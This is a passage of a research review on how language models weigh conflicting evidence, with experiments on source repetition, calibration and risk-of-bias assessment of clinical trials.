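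Jung and colleagues also put the 268 questions to three products that people already use for health information. Google AI Overview is the summary above ordinary search results, Google AI Mode is a conversational version of Google's search, and OpenEvidence is a service for clinicians. The searches were not filtered, so all three products could in principle find the Cochrane reviews.

| Product | Precision | Recall | F1 | Conclusions with a contradiction |
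|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Mode | 0.443 | 0.380 | 0.361 | 59.0% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.508 | 0.367 | 0.384 | 56.3% |
| OpenEvidence | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 | 50.8% |

The products' scores are fairly compared with the open-search scores above, where OpenEvidence would rank just ahead of o3-deep-research. Only 3.0% of OpenEvidence's facts contradicted the review, but it left out about half of what the reviewers said. Jung and colleagues blame the products' errors on poor synthesis, since the answers were available. The audit can't establish this, because it scored only the final answers and a product may not have opened a review that was on the web.

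### Reversing a trial's result

Another way to tell whether a model is relying on memory or on the text it reads is to make the two support different answers. Windisch (2026) did this in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, using 250 randomised cancer trials from seven major journals. Each trial had one primary endpoint, the main outcome the researchers had chosen to judge success. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer in one word whether the trial had met that endpoint.

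In one condition, the models read an abstract with the result reversed. The edits changed as little as possible. For example, the abstract of a trial that had met its endpoint now reported that the trial had missed it, while the patients, treatments and methods usually stayed the same. Other conditions removed text, and in the most extreme one the models saw only the article's DOI, a string of characters that identifies it.

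| What the models saw | Correct answers across the three models |
|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96–97% |
| Title only | 79–88% |
| Identifier only | 63–67% |
| Title and abstract, result reversed | 96–99% |
| Title and abstract, result reversed, plus the original identifier | 95–99% |

In the last two rows, an answer is correct if it matches the reversed result. The models almost always followed the text, even when it contradicted the real result.

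The identifier alone gave the models little help. Since 58.4% of the trials had succeeded, a model could score 58.4% by always answering "positive", and only GPT-5.2, at 67%, scored clearly higher. Its score may not reflect memory of the trials, because an identifier can reveal the journal and the year, which might help it guess the result.

The titles are better evidence that the models knew something about the trials. Only 13 of the 250 titles needed editing to reverse the result, so few can have revealed it, yet the models judged the result correctly from the titles at least 79% of the time. They may have recognised famous trials, known which drugs later became standard treatment or picked up hints in the wording. When the abstract stated a result explicitly, the models nearly always accepted it over what they already knew. Including the original identifier made them at most slightly less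 likely to accept a reversed result. When failed trials had been rewritten as successes, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the new result 92% of the time without the identifier and 90% with it.

This is good evidence that models can put a supplied text ahead of their memory. But the task is much easier than weighing several studies. Most abstracts include a fairly direct statement of whether the trial succeeded, so a model can do well by finding that statement and copying it.

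When studies conflict, no single sentence gives the answer. The model has to extract each study's effect and precision, combine them and decide how much the flaws matter. It is also less obvious how the verdict should respond to a change in one study. Suppose the HIV trial that found significantly more IRIS with early treatment were edited to report significantly less. The evidence would still be two small trials with serious weaknesses, so the right answer would probably be "uncertain" either way. A model that followed the clearest statement would switch from "higher" to "lower", although switching like this earned nearly full marks on the cancer trials.

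Conflicting studies also give a model more opportunity to rely on memory. If one abstract reports a benefit and another reports none, the model could side with the result it remembers as accepted. Windisch warns that the findings may not extend to subtle contradictions or to synthesis across several documents, so they are compatible with the SciConBench results, where models seem to have relied heavily on what they already knew.

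### Leakage in other evaluations

Few evaluations of AI on systematic reviews include controls like these, and researchers often can't check for leakage afterwards. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 536 papers but could not determine whether the models had been trained on them, because OpenAI doesn't disclose which documents it trains on. It argues that memory was probably not the main influence, partly because the models did worst on items that required judgement, where memory would help least. But models that relied on memory would also do worst on those items.

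Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined 229 evaluations covering 440 tasks, such as selecting studies and extracting data, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026). They looked for basic safeguards, including whether the evaluators had fixed the test set before they began adjusting their prompts. If evaluators adjust a prompt while checking it against the test answers, the prompt becomes fitted to those answers and the final score will be too high. For 439 of the 440 tasks (99.8%), the evaluators didn't report this precaution, though some may have taken it without saying so. For 47.5% of the tasks, the evaluators nonetheless described the models as ready for practical use, almost always with qualifications.

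## Do models weigh evidence or count documents?

Counting sources is sometimes a good way to answer a question, and the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet worked out when. Suppose five sources each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. The majority is right whenever at least three of the five are:

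10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time, more often than any single source. By Condorcet's theorem, its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of such sources grows.

The theorem requires each source to be right more than half the time. If each of the five sources is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, and adding more sources lowers that percentage. Vote counting in meta-analysis fails in the same way when each trial of a working treatment has only a 30% chance of a significant result.

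Independence matters just as much. If four of the sources copied the fifth, all five always agree and are right 70% of the time, so the copies add nothing. Most real sources fall somewhere in between. For numerical estimates with equally large errors, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for how many independent sources k related ones are worth:

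equivalent number of independent sources = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two sources' errors. If it is 0.5, five sources give about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand give slightly less than two independent ones would. Pain trials in which patients know their treatment and rate their own pain may have correlated errors, since the patients' hopes would bias every result in the same direction.

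Sources also differ in reliability. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. A source that is right 70% of the time multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.3, while one that is right 90% of the time multiplies them by 9. If two independent 70% sources disagree with a 90% source, their combined factor is 5.4, so the 90% source is probably right. With a third such 70% source, the combined factor would be 12.7, and the three would probably be right.

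A good answer should depend partly on how many sources there are, so to identify a model that merely counts documents, experimenters have to add documents that contain no new information.

### Repeating a source

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables about a person, building or event. The subjects were invented, so the answers could not have come from training data. The two tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values.

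Schuster and colleagues also invented the sources, which were government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users. They measured how much a model's probability for each answer changed when they named the sources, and showed every pair of tables in both orders. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. Government agencies ranked first overall and newspapers second.

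They then set a government agency against social media users in three arrangements. The table shows how far each moved the models' answers, compared with one table from one user.

| Evidence opposing the government table | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two different users | 33.9 |
| One table, attributed to both users | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 |

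The first two arrangements contain the same information, since two users make the same claim in each. A model that counted sources would respond the same way to both. Instead, all the models switched to the social media answer in the first arrangement but kept the government's in the second. In the third, one user's table appeared twice, and all the models switched again. The models responded mostly to the repeated text and much less to the number of people behind it.

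It is hard to say how much weight two social media users should get against a government agency, because the experiment doesn't establish how often the users or the agency are right. But reading the same user's table twice is no reason to believe it more. In another test, the models could also reply that the question couldn't be answered, a sensible response to two unattributed tables that disagree. Seven of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 3%.

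Schuster and colleagues tried two remedies. They first instructed models to assess the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases not enough to restore the original preference for government sources. They also further trained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. Together with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 78% in conflicts between government and social media sources, although the training had used only newspapers and named individuals.

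That is a large improvement, but nobody knows whether it would hold for real documents, where repetition is harder to recognise. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the duplicate table would also work in an experiment this simple. All the models had to answer without reasoning step by step, so models that reason first might do better.

### Reprints and rewrites

This kind of repetition is common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet, usually because the outlets shared a news agency or owner. They then asked four models whether claims about invented people were true. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted. The models accepted the true claims at nearly the same rates, since they had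 no way to tell which claims were true.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Three copies of a report convinced the two small models far more than one report did, and telling them that the copies came from one source made no significant difference. For the two Gemini models, the added effect of three copies could be due to chance.

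Gemini 2.5 Pro responded most strongly to the note, but it overcorrected. It accepted 64% of the claims when given one report, so it should have accepted about 64% when given three copies of that report, but it accepted none. This was partly because it had to choose between "true" and "false". When it could also answer "unsure", it did so for every claim with the note, which is reasonable. It also accepted only 1% of the claims when a table listed the same original story for all three reports and the prompt didn't advise it what to conclude. So it can use information about where reports come from, at least when someone supplies it.

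None of this looks like simple counting. Llama 3.2 accepted fewer claims with ten copies (44%) than with three, and none when the three copies came from a single outlet, so it seems to have responded to the variety of outlets. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, however, showing a single source twice swayed every model, including Llama 3.2 of the same size. Only one of the two tasks has a rival claim, so the effect of repetition probably depends a good deal on how the question is set up.

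### Telling a model to count each source once

Telling a model to count each source only once prevents copies from being counted twice, but two reports from one source can each contain something new, as when a laboratory runs an experiment twice. Shao and colleagues tested the instruction on a puzzle with an exact answer. Two sources each issue three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. The prompt states how strongly errors by the same source are correlated.

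If the errors are unrelated, the starting probability is 50% and all six reports agree, the odds are (0.65/0.35)⁶, or about 41 to 1. That is a probability of 97.6%. Counting each source once leaves only two reports and a probability of 77.5%.

When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their answers got worse, with probabilities typically about 21 percentage points from the correct ones. Nearly all of that error came from the instruction itself, so without it the two models must have been almost exactly right. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, also got worse in this case but improved when each source's three reports were effectively copies.

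Recent models can therefore combine many reports very accurately when the prompt gives numbers for how reliable the reports are and how closely they are related. Medical studies don't come with those numbers, so a model reading several trials from one company has to estimate how much their errors overlap.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models more often adopt a source's mistake when it matches an answer they already considered plausible.

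### Relevance, recency and order

If models don't simply count documents, they may rely on other surface features. In an early study of this, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) built ConflictingQA, a set of contentious questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed models pairs of paragraphs from real web pages, one supporting "yes" and the other "no", and told the models to use only that text. A paragraph's *win rate* was the share of its pairings in which the model gave that paragraph's answer.

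Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, although the line contained no evidence. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect on the win rate or slightly lowered it. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Asking the models which paragraphs were convincing would not have revealed this, because their ratings had little relation to the win rates. Schuster and colleagues found better agreement with the newer models they tested, but in 38 of 195 comparisons, a model named one source as more credible when asked directly and favoured the other in its answers.

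Models can also give more weight to how recent evidence is than to how reliable it is. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models a series of risk measurements and a written summary that pointed to the opposite conclusion. The models had to predict whether the next measurement would be high or low. In one version, the more recent source was always right. In another, both sources covered the same period, but one was marked as unreliable and the other was always right. The models followed the more recent source more consistently than they followed the reliable one.

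The comparison is somewhat uneven because Carletti and colleagues made the numbers "unreliable" by removing half of them. Eight of 16 measurements can still show a clear trend, so a model had some reason to keep using them. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Still, a strong preference for recent evidence would be a problem in medicine, where a small new trial shouldn't override a large older one just because it is newer.

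Evidence also generally had more influence when it came later in the prompt. The largest errors occurred when the prompt included a forecast from an external tool. The models were told that the tool had used the same measurements they could see, so the forecast contained no new observations. Yet when the measurements came first and the incorrect forecast second, the Qwen3 and Gemma models often followed the forecast almost every time.

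### Does the answer admit that the sources conflict?

An answer that mentions the disagreement can help a reader be more careful, even if the model chooses the wrong side. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure whether answers do this. A language model splits an answer into individual claims and labels every source document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim is contested if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The main score is the share of contested claims, so lower is better. A second score accounts for the balance of documents, so a claim that three documents support and one contradicts scores 0.25.

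Careful wording lowers the score because a document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of the claim. For example, some documents may recommend vaccination for everyone, while others warn against it for people with severe allergies. "Everyone should get vaccinated" is then contested, but "most people should get vaccinated, with exceptions for some allergies" has support from both groups.

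Liu and colleagues had three models write short reports based on conflicting passages for 100 ConflictingQA questions, and varied how firmly they asked for balance in the prompt.

| Model | No request for balance | Brief request to hedge | Detailed rules for handling conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 53% | 51% | 51% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 52% | 56% |

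About half of the claims were contested no matter what the prompt asked for. Liu and colleagues call these results suggestive, partly because the scoring can penalise a balanced report. If a model writes that one source found a benefit and another found none, the scoring program may split the sentence into two one-sided claims and count both as contested.

ConflictScore also treats all documents as equally reliable, which is a more basic problem for judging a systematic review. Suppose nine sound trials find no benefit and a badly flawed one finds a large benefit. If a report correctly concludes that there is no benefit, the score would still count that conclusion as contested. ConflictScore can help detect hidden disagreement, but it doesn't measure how well the model resolved it.

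Liu and colleagues also told models about the conflicts in their sources and let them answer again. On the newer two-choice version of TruthfulQA, this raised the accuracy of four models by one to four percentage points, though prompting alone produced part of the gain. In one failure that looks very much like document counting, a model first answered correctly that chewing gum is legal in Singapore and that only importing and selling it are illegal. After it was told about the conflict, it switched to the wrong answer because several authoritative-looking pages said that chewing was illegal.

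### Measuring how far evidence should move a model

A model that weighs evidence should not only choose the right answer but also adjust its confidence by the right amount. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and found that the models usually became more confident when they received correct supporting evidence. But an irrelevant passage, which should leave confidence unchanged, lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence on science questions from 85% to 71%. Misleading solutions to maths problems raised its confidence from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

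Researchers judge the size of a change in confidence using the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of a result if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds before the result by the Bayes factor gives the odds after it. If a model reads a result and its confidence in the hypothesis rises from 50% to 80%, its odds go from 1 (0.5/0.5) to 4 (0.8/0.2), so it has treated the result as having a Bayes factor of 4.

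Taking logarithms lets researchers add the effects of successive results instead of multiplying them. One unit is the *deciban*, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the Bayes factor. A factor of 4 is about 6 decibans, which would raise a model's probability estimate from 20% to 50%, or from 90% to only 97%, because the odds quadruple each time. An equally strong result in the opposite direction would add −6 decibans and cancel the first.

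### Predicting experiments the model hasn't seen

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) uses these measures in a benchmark called EDB-Bio. Most of the researchers work at the company Edison Scientific. The benchmark contains 96,000 hypotheses about whether a drug changes a gene's activity in cancer cells, whether cancer cells depend on a gene, or whether a genetic variant affects a human trait. A real experiment tested each hypothesis, but the model doesn't see the result. Instead, it reads up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant, and estimates the probability that the hidden result supports the hypothesis.

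One hypothesis was that the drug belumosudil lowers the activity of the gene SGMS2 in a line of bowel cancer cells. The evidence included tests of the drug in two other cell lines, and the gene became more active in both. A model given these results put the probability that the hypothesis was true at 20%.

This design has an advantage over tests based on systematic reviews because its correct answer comes from an experiment rather than reviewers' judgement. But it tests a narrower skill, because each result comes in a standard format with its effect and statistical significance. The model doesn't have to extract numbers from an article or notice that a trial was unblinded.

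Igoe and colleagues score the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the experiment supports the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the hypothesis is supported and 0.64 if it isn't. Half of the hypotheses are supported, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

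Claude Opus 5 scored 0.277 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.288, both slightly worse than that constant forecast. Yet both were better than chance (50%) at telling supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. In a random pair with one of each, Opus 5 gave the supported hypothesis the higher probability about 75% of the time and Sol about 74%. Their weakness was *calibration*, how closely stated probabilities match how often predictions come true. Their stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 24 percentage points for Opus 5 and 26 for Sol, mostly because they were too low.

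Part of this may be due to the benchmark more than the models. Only about 9% of measurements in the original drug data are significant, and dependencies are about as rare in the cancer gene data, but Igoe and colleagues chose the hypotheses so that half would be supported. A biologist who didn't know this would sensibly give low probabilities. The results for genetic variants fit this explanation. That evidence comes from a catalogue of mostly positive findings, and Opus 5 scored 0.202 there, well below 0.25. Telling models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

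### Overreaction, order and conflicting results

The size of each update is a fairer test because it depends much less on the model's starting estimate. Igoe and colleagues revealed the evidence one result at a time and recorded the change in decibans. On average, every model's estimate rose after supporting results, fell after opposing ones, and changed little after inconclusive ones. A model that merely counted documents would not be expected to treat inconclusive results differently.

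The updates were too large, however. If a model's updates are well calibrated, hypotheses it has just raised by 6 decibans should have about four times the odds of being supported, compared with hypotheses that started at a similar probability and hardly moved. For all the untrained models, the actual difference was smaller. The worst was Qwen3 30B when it answered without reasoning first. Its updates were about eight times too large, so when it moved from 50% to 80%, it should have moved only to about 54%. Igoe and colleagues caution that random variation in a model's stated probabilities makes overreaction look worse than it is.

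A model can change its forecast too much in response to each result and still give probabilities that are too low overall.

Two further tests checked whether the models were consistent. One placed the same strong piece of evidence at different positions among ten results. The other gave a model a supporting result, an equally strong opposing result, and then both together. The effect of the pair should equal the sum of the two separate effects. The table includes two versions of Ibis0, which Igoe and colleagues made by further training Qwen3 30B on EDB-Bio.

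| Model | Brier score | Correct ranking of a pair | Extra effect of evidence placed first (decibans) | Inconsistency on conflicting results (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 75% | −0.27 | 1.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 74% | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 30B, no reasoning | 0.334 | 66% | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 77% | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0, classifier version | 0.177 | 82% | +1.01 | 4.16 |

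Several models showed real but small order effects. Opus 5 favoured later evidence by 0.27 decibans, which is less than two percentage points at a probability of 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol had no detectable order effect, and it combined conflicting results almost exactly as its separate responses would predict. This is much more orderly than the behaviour of the small models that Carletti and colleagues tested. But consistency doesn't make the separate responses correct, because a model could overreact to each result and still combine its responses consistently.

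### Training a model to give better probabilities

Igoe and colleagues trained Ibis0 with *proper scoring rules*, which give the best expected score to a forecaster who states the true probability. One such rule is the Brier score, where lower is better. If something has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while an overly cautious forecast of 50% gets 0.25 and an overconfident forecast of 100% gets 0.30.

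The training improved both calibration and ranking. The version of Ibis0 that states a probability without reasoning first was off by about three percentage points on average. Its updates were also close to the right size, and it was the only model for which Igoe and colleagues couldn't rule out perfectly sized updates. Letting it reason in writing first didn't help; its Brier score was slightly worse, at 0.207.

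The classifier version, which outputs a number directly instead of writing it, had the best Brier score but was much less consistent. Its updates were more than twice as large as they should have been, and it had the largest order effect in the table. A good overall score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model handles each piece of evidence well.

The score doesn't guarantee that the evidence mattered much, either. On the genetic questions, the classifier gave the correct outcome an average probability of 73% before it saw any evidence, and all 16 results added only five percentage points. Igoe and colleagues attribute the high starting probability to what the classifier had learned in training about many neighbouring genetic variants. People tend to inherit these variants together, so they have similar associations with traits.

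The benefits were also partly specific to the fields in the training data. Igoe and colleagues trained classifiers on two of the three fields and tested them on the third. The classifier with no training on drug experiments kept 70% of the improvement in Brier score when tested on them. The one with no training on genetic questions kept only 26% and scored 0.299, worse than always answering 50%. Calibration carried over better than ranking, perhaps because half of the hypotheses in each field were supported. In a new field, the classifiers gave probabilities in a suitable range but were no better than the untrained model at separating the hypotheses that experiments would support from the rest.

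## Can models judge how far a study can be trusted?

Several of the experiments above gave the model a measure of reliability along with the evidence, such as a source's error rate or a result's statistical significance. Medical articles don't come with a measure of bias, so reviewers have to judge it from the description of the methods, usually with a form such as RoB 2. Researchers have tested whether language models can fill in these forms.

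*Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Post-COVID-19 Condition*, a review of an electrical treatment for long COVID, used Claude models to fill in the RoB 2 form. The reviewers uploaded the full articles and told the models to act as methodologists trained in RoB 2. For each of the form's five domains, the model had to answer the factual questions, choose a rating and give a short reason that cited the text. Two of the reviewers also filled in the form themselves before looking at the models' answers.

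### Measuring agreement

Scoring a model by how often its ratings match human ones can be very misleading. Suppose human reviewers rate 90 of 100 trials as low risk and 10 as high risk. One model rates every trial as low risk without reading any of them. Another reads them all and rates 10 as high risk, but the reviewers agree on only five of those. Both models match the reviewers on 90 trials.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

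kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if they assigned their ratings at random in the same proportions. For the model that reads nothing, it is 90%, so kappa is 0. For the other model, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

Kappa can be low despite few mismatches when nearly all trials belong in one category, because chance agreement is then so high that those mismatches remove most of the possible agreement beyond chance. *Gwet's AC1* therefore estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, its estimate is 2 × q × (1 − q), where q is the average share of trials that the two raters call low risk.

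| Model | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates every trial "low" | 90% | 0 | 0.89 |
| Finds half of the high-risk trials | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |

The model that reads nothing gets a slightly higher AC1 than the one that finds half of the flawed trials. When most of the trials are sound, a high AC1 is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect flaws.

Weighted versions of both measures, including one called AC2, also give partial credit for near misses. *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models*, which covered only nine trials, gave about 83% of full credit to a rating one step from the human one on a four-step scale.

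### Four models on 200 trials

*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, compared four models' ratings with published human ratings. Half of the 200 trials came from Cochrane reviews that had used RoB 1, the older and simpler form. The other half came from meta-analyses in leading medical journals that had used RoB 2. Each model read the full articles and any available protocols, and rated each trial twice in separate sessions.

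| Model | Kappa with reviewers, RoB 1 | Kappa with reviewers, RoB 2 | Kappa with itself, RoB 2 | High-risk trials found, RoB 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 50% |
| Grok 3 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 20% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 5% |

None of the models agreed with the reviewers' RoB 2 ratings significantly more than expected by chance. Gemini had the highest kappa even though it missed nearly all the high-risk trials. The models were generally stricter than the reviewers, and at most half of each model's high-risk ratings matched the reviewers'. The published ratings may have been in the models' training data, but that should have raised agreement.

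Missing protocols explain part of the problem. To judge whether researchers reported only their best results, a reader needs to know what they had planned to report. The models did not retrieve publicly available protocols, even when they had correctly identified the registration number, and they often marked the trial down for the lack of one. Nyrhi and colleagues ran the models without any extra features, so the models may not have been able to search. When Nyrhi and colleagues replaced those ratings with the reviewers' own, kappa for selective reporting rose to about 0.95 for the best two models, so nearly all the disagreement in that domain came from missing protocols. But agreement on the overall rating hardly improved, which shows that the models were also too strict elsewhere.

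### Human reviewers disagree too

A kappa of 0.13 is low, but Nyrhi and colleagues cite values of only 0.15 to 0.20 for trained reviewers using RoB 2. If two careful teams agree so little, even an excellent model can't agree closely with whichever team's ratings were published.

*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of disagreement on the same 50 trials, each from a different meta-analysis. It compared ratings by the original reviewers, a new panel of three people who had not seen those ratings, and o3 with web access. The table gives weighted kappas.

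| Domain of RoB 2 | o3 and the panel | Original reviewers and the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Deviations from the intended treatment | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Missing outcome data | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Measurement of the outcome | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Selection of the reported result | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Overall rating | 0.23 | 0.36 |

In three of the five domains, o3 agreed with the panel slightly more than the original reviewers did. With only 50 trials, the margins of error are too wide to rank o3 against the reviewers, but the results are far from showing a clear human advantage. The panel's members agreed with one another more than either o3 or the reviewers agreed with the panel. Their kappa for the overall rating was 0.56 before they settled their differences.

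o3 was again the strictest rater. It rated 17 trials as high risk, compared with 11 for the panel and six for the original reviewers. Seven of o3's high-risk trials had a low-risk rating from the original reviewers, and the reverse never happened. It would be natural to conclude that o3 is too suspicious, but the panel was also stricter than the original reviewers, and Gandhi and colleagues suggest that optimism or conflicts of interest may affect reviewers' ratings of the trials in their own reviews. The original reviewers also broke the form's rules at least once, by giving a trial a high-risk rating in one domain and a low-risk rating overall.

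Other studies report much higher scores, and much of the difference comes from how they measure accuracy. An early test on 30 trials, *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, found two models correct more than 84.5% of the time. It used a modified form that, according to Gandhi and colleagues, relies on extracting explicit statements. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, three models were right about 93% to 98% of the time on randomisation and selective reporting with only two possible ratings. Their accuracy was substantially lower when they had to match the exact level of risk. otto-SR's near-perfect score, described earlier, was measured against adjudicated ratings. Adjudicators who choose between existing answers may accept any defensible one, whereas the reviewers who produced the published ratings never saw the model's answer.

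### Which judgements go wrong

Human disagreement can't fully explain the models' poor scores. Wang, Murad and Rajjo, of the Mayo Clinic, tested Claude, Gemini and GPT with ROBINS-I, the form for studies without random assignment. They used 171 studies to which two human teams had already given the same domain ratings. Requiring that agreement should have removed many of the debatable cases. Each model rated every study twice, and a rating counted towards accuracy only if the model had given it both times.

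Gemini matched the agreed overall rating 40% of the time and GPT 23%. Claude was the most consistent, giving the same rating in both runs 80% to 98% of the time depending on the domain, but it matched the human ratings only 14% to 69% of the time. A model can evidently apply the wrong standard very reliably. (The published AC1 for Gemini's overall rating is 0.67, which is higher than its raw agreement. An ordinary AC1 can't be, so the calculation presumably gave credit for near misses.)

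Agreement with the reviewers varied by domain. Gemini matched them on 80% of ratings for deviations from the intended treatment and 74% for measurement of the outcome. GPT matched them on 63% for measurement but only 14% for the selection of participants, which was no better than chance. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* (Adam, Agai and colleagues, 2026) also found that models did worst on selection bias. A reader judging selection has to imagine who could have entered the study but didn't, and the article may include little about those people.

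In randomised trials, by contrast, "selection bias" mostly means poor randomisation, and models assess its risk comparatively well. *Measuring Risk of Bias in Biomedical Reports* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced RoBBR, a benchmark of 3,395 expert ratings. A model reads an article and the definition of one type of bias, then rates the risk of that bias. GPT-4o, the best of the 2024 models tested, had an average macro-F1 of 0.42 out of 1. It scored 0.51 on selection bias and 0.55 on bias from patients or carers knowing the treatment, but only 0.37 on missing data, 0.34 on selective reporting and 0.33 on deviations from the intended treatment.

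Wang and colleagues note that the easier questions can often be answered from a single phrase. "Opaque envelope", for example, suggests that staff could not foresee which treatment the next patient would get. Judging selective reporting may require reading the whole article. This difference doesn't fully explain which domains are hard for models, since deviations from treatment were GPT-4o's weakest domain in RoBBR but Gemini's strongest in the ROBINS-I study.

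RoBBR also tests two steps towards a rating separately. When asked to find the sentences behind the reviewers' judgement, GPT-4o found enough to cover 48% of the points in their written justification, compared with 39% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked to pick the correct justification from seven, Sonnet did better, at 60% against 47%. The two models had nearly the same score on the main task, so models with similar scores can have different weaknesses. Finding the right sentences helps. When GPT-4o rated studies from selected sentences alone, it scored 0.32 with the ones Sonnet had found and 0.46 with the right ones. But 0.46 is still low, so most of the difficulty remains even when the model is given the right sentences.

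### Newer models and their own answers

*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models' ratings follow from their own answers. This can be checked because RoB 2 has an algorithm for turning answers into ratings. If a model answers that patients knew their treatment and that this probably influenced their pain scores, the algorithm rates the measurement of pain as at high risk of bias. A model that then rates it as low risk has contradicted itself, regardless of the trial's actual risk of bias.

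Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the ten models.

| Step | How often Gemini 3.1 Pro was consistent |
|---|---|
| Answering follow-up questions only when they apply | 98.9% |
| Giving each domain the rating its answers lead to | 87.6% |
| Giving the overall rating its domain ratings lead to | 99.6% |
| Completing the whole form without a contradiction | 45.1% |

GPT 5.1 completed 23.8% of forms without a contradiction and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 29.9%. Huang and colleagues describe this as a catastrophic compounding of errors, but most of Gemini's contradictions were in one domain, deviations from the intended treatment, where its rating followed from its answers only 58% of the time. If contradictions in the five domains were independent, Gemini would complete about 47% of forms without one, which is almost exactly its actual rate. Without that domain, the figure would be 81%.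 The domain is awkward because it covers both how people behaved during the trial and how the researchers analysed the results.

An easy remedy is to let the model answer the questions and have a program work out the ratings. Huang and colleagues report that enforcing the rules this way improved accuracy by 2% to 24%, depending on the model. The program can't correct the model's wrong answers to the questions.

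Another part of their benchmark uses 1,048 ratings for which experts had quoted the supporting passage. Even when Gemini 3.1 Pro quoted almost the same passage as the experts, it gave the wrong rating 19% of the time, and most of the other models did so 22% to 28% of the time. Huang and colleagues call a rating a "blind guess" if it is correct but its quotation does not closely match the experts', and 32% to 48% of all ratings fit that description. The term seems too harsh, because another sentence in the article may support the same rating. The share also depends heavily on how close a match they required. For Gemini 3 Flash, it was 46.5% under the strictest requirement and 3.1% under the loosest, so very few of its correct ratings came with a wholly different quotation.

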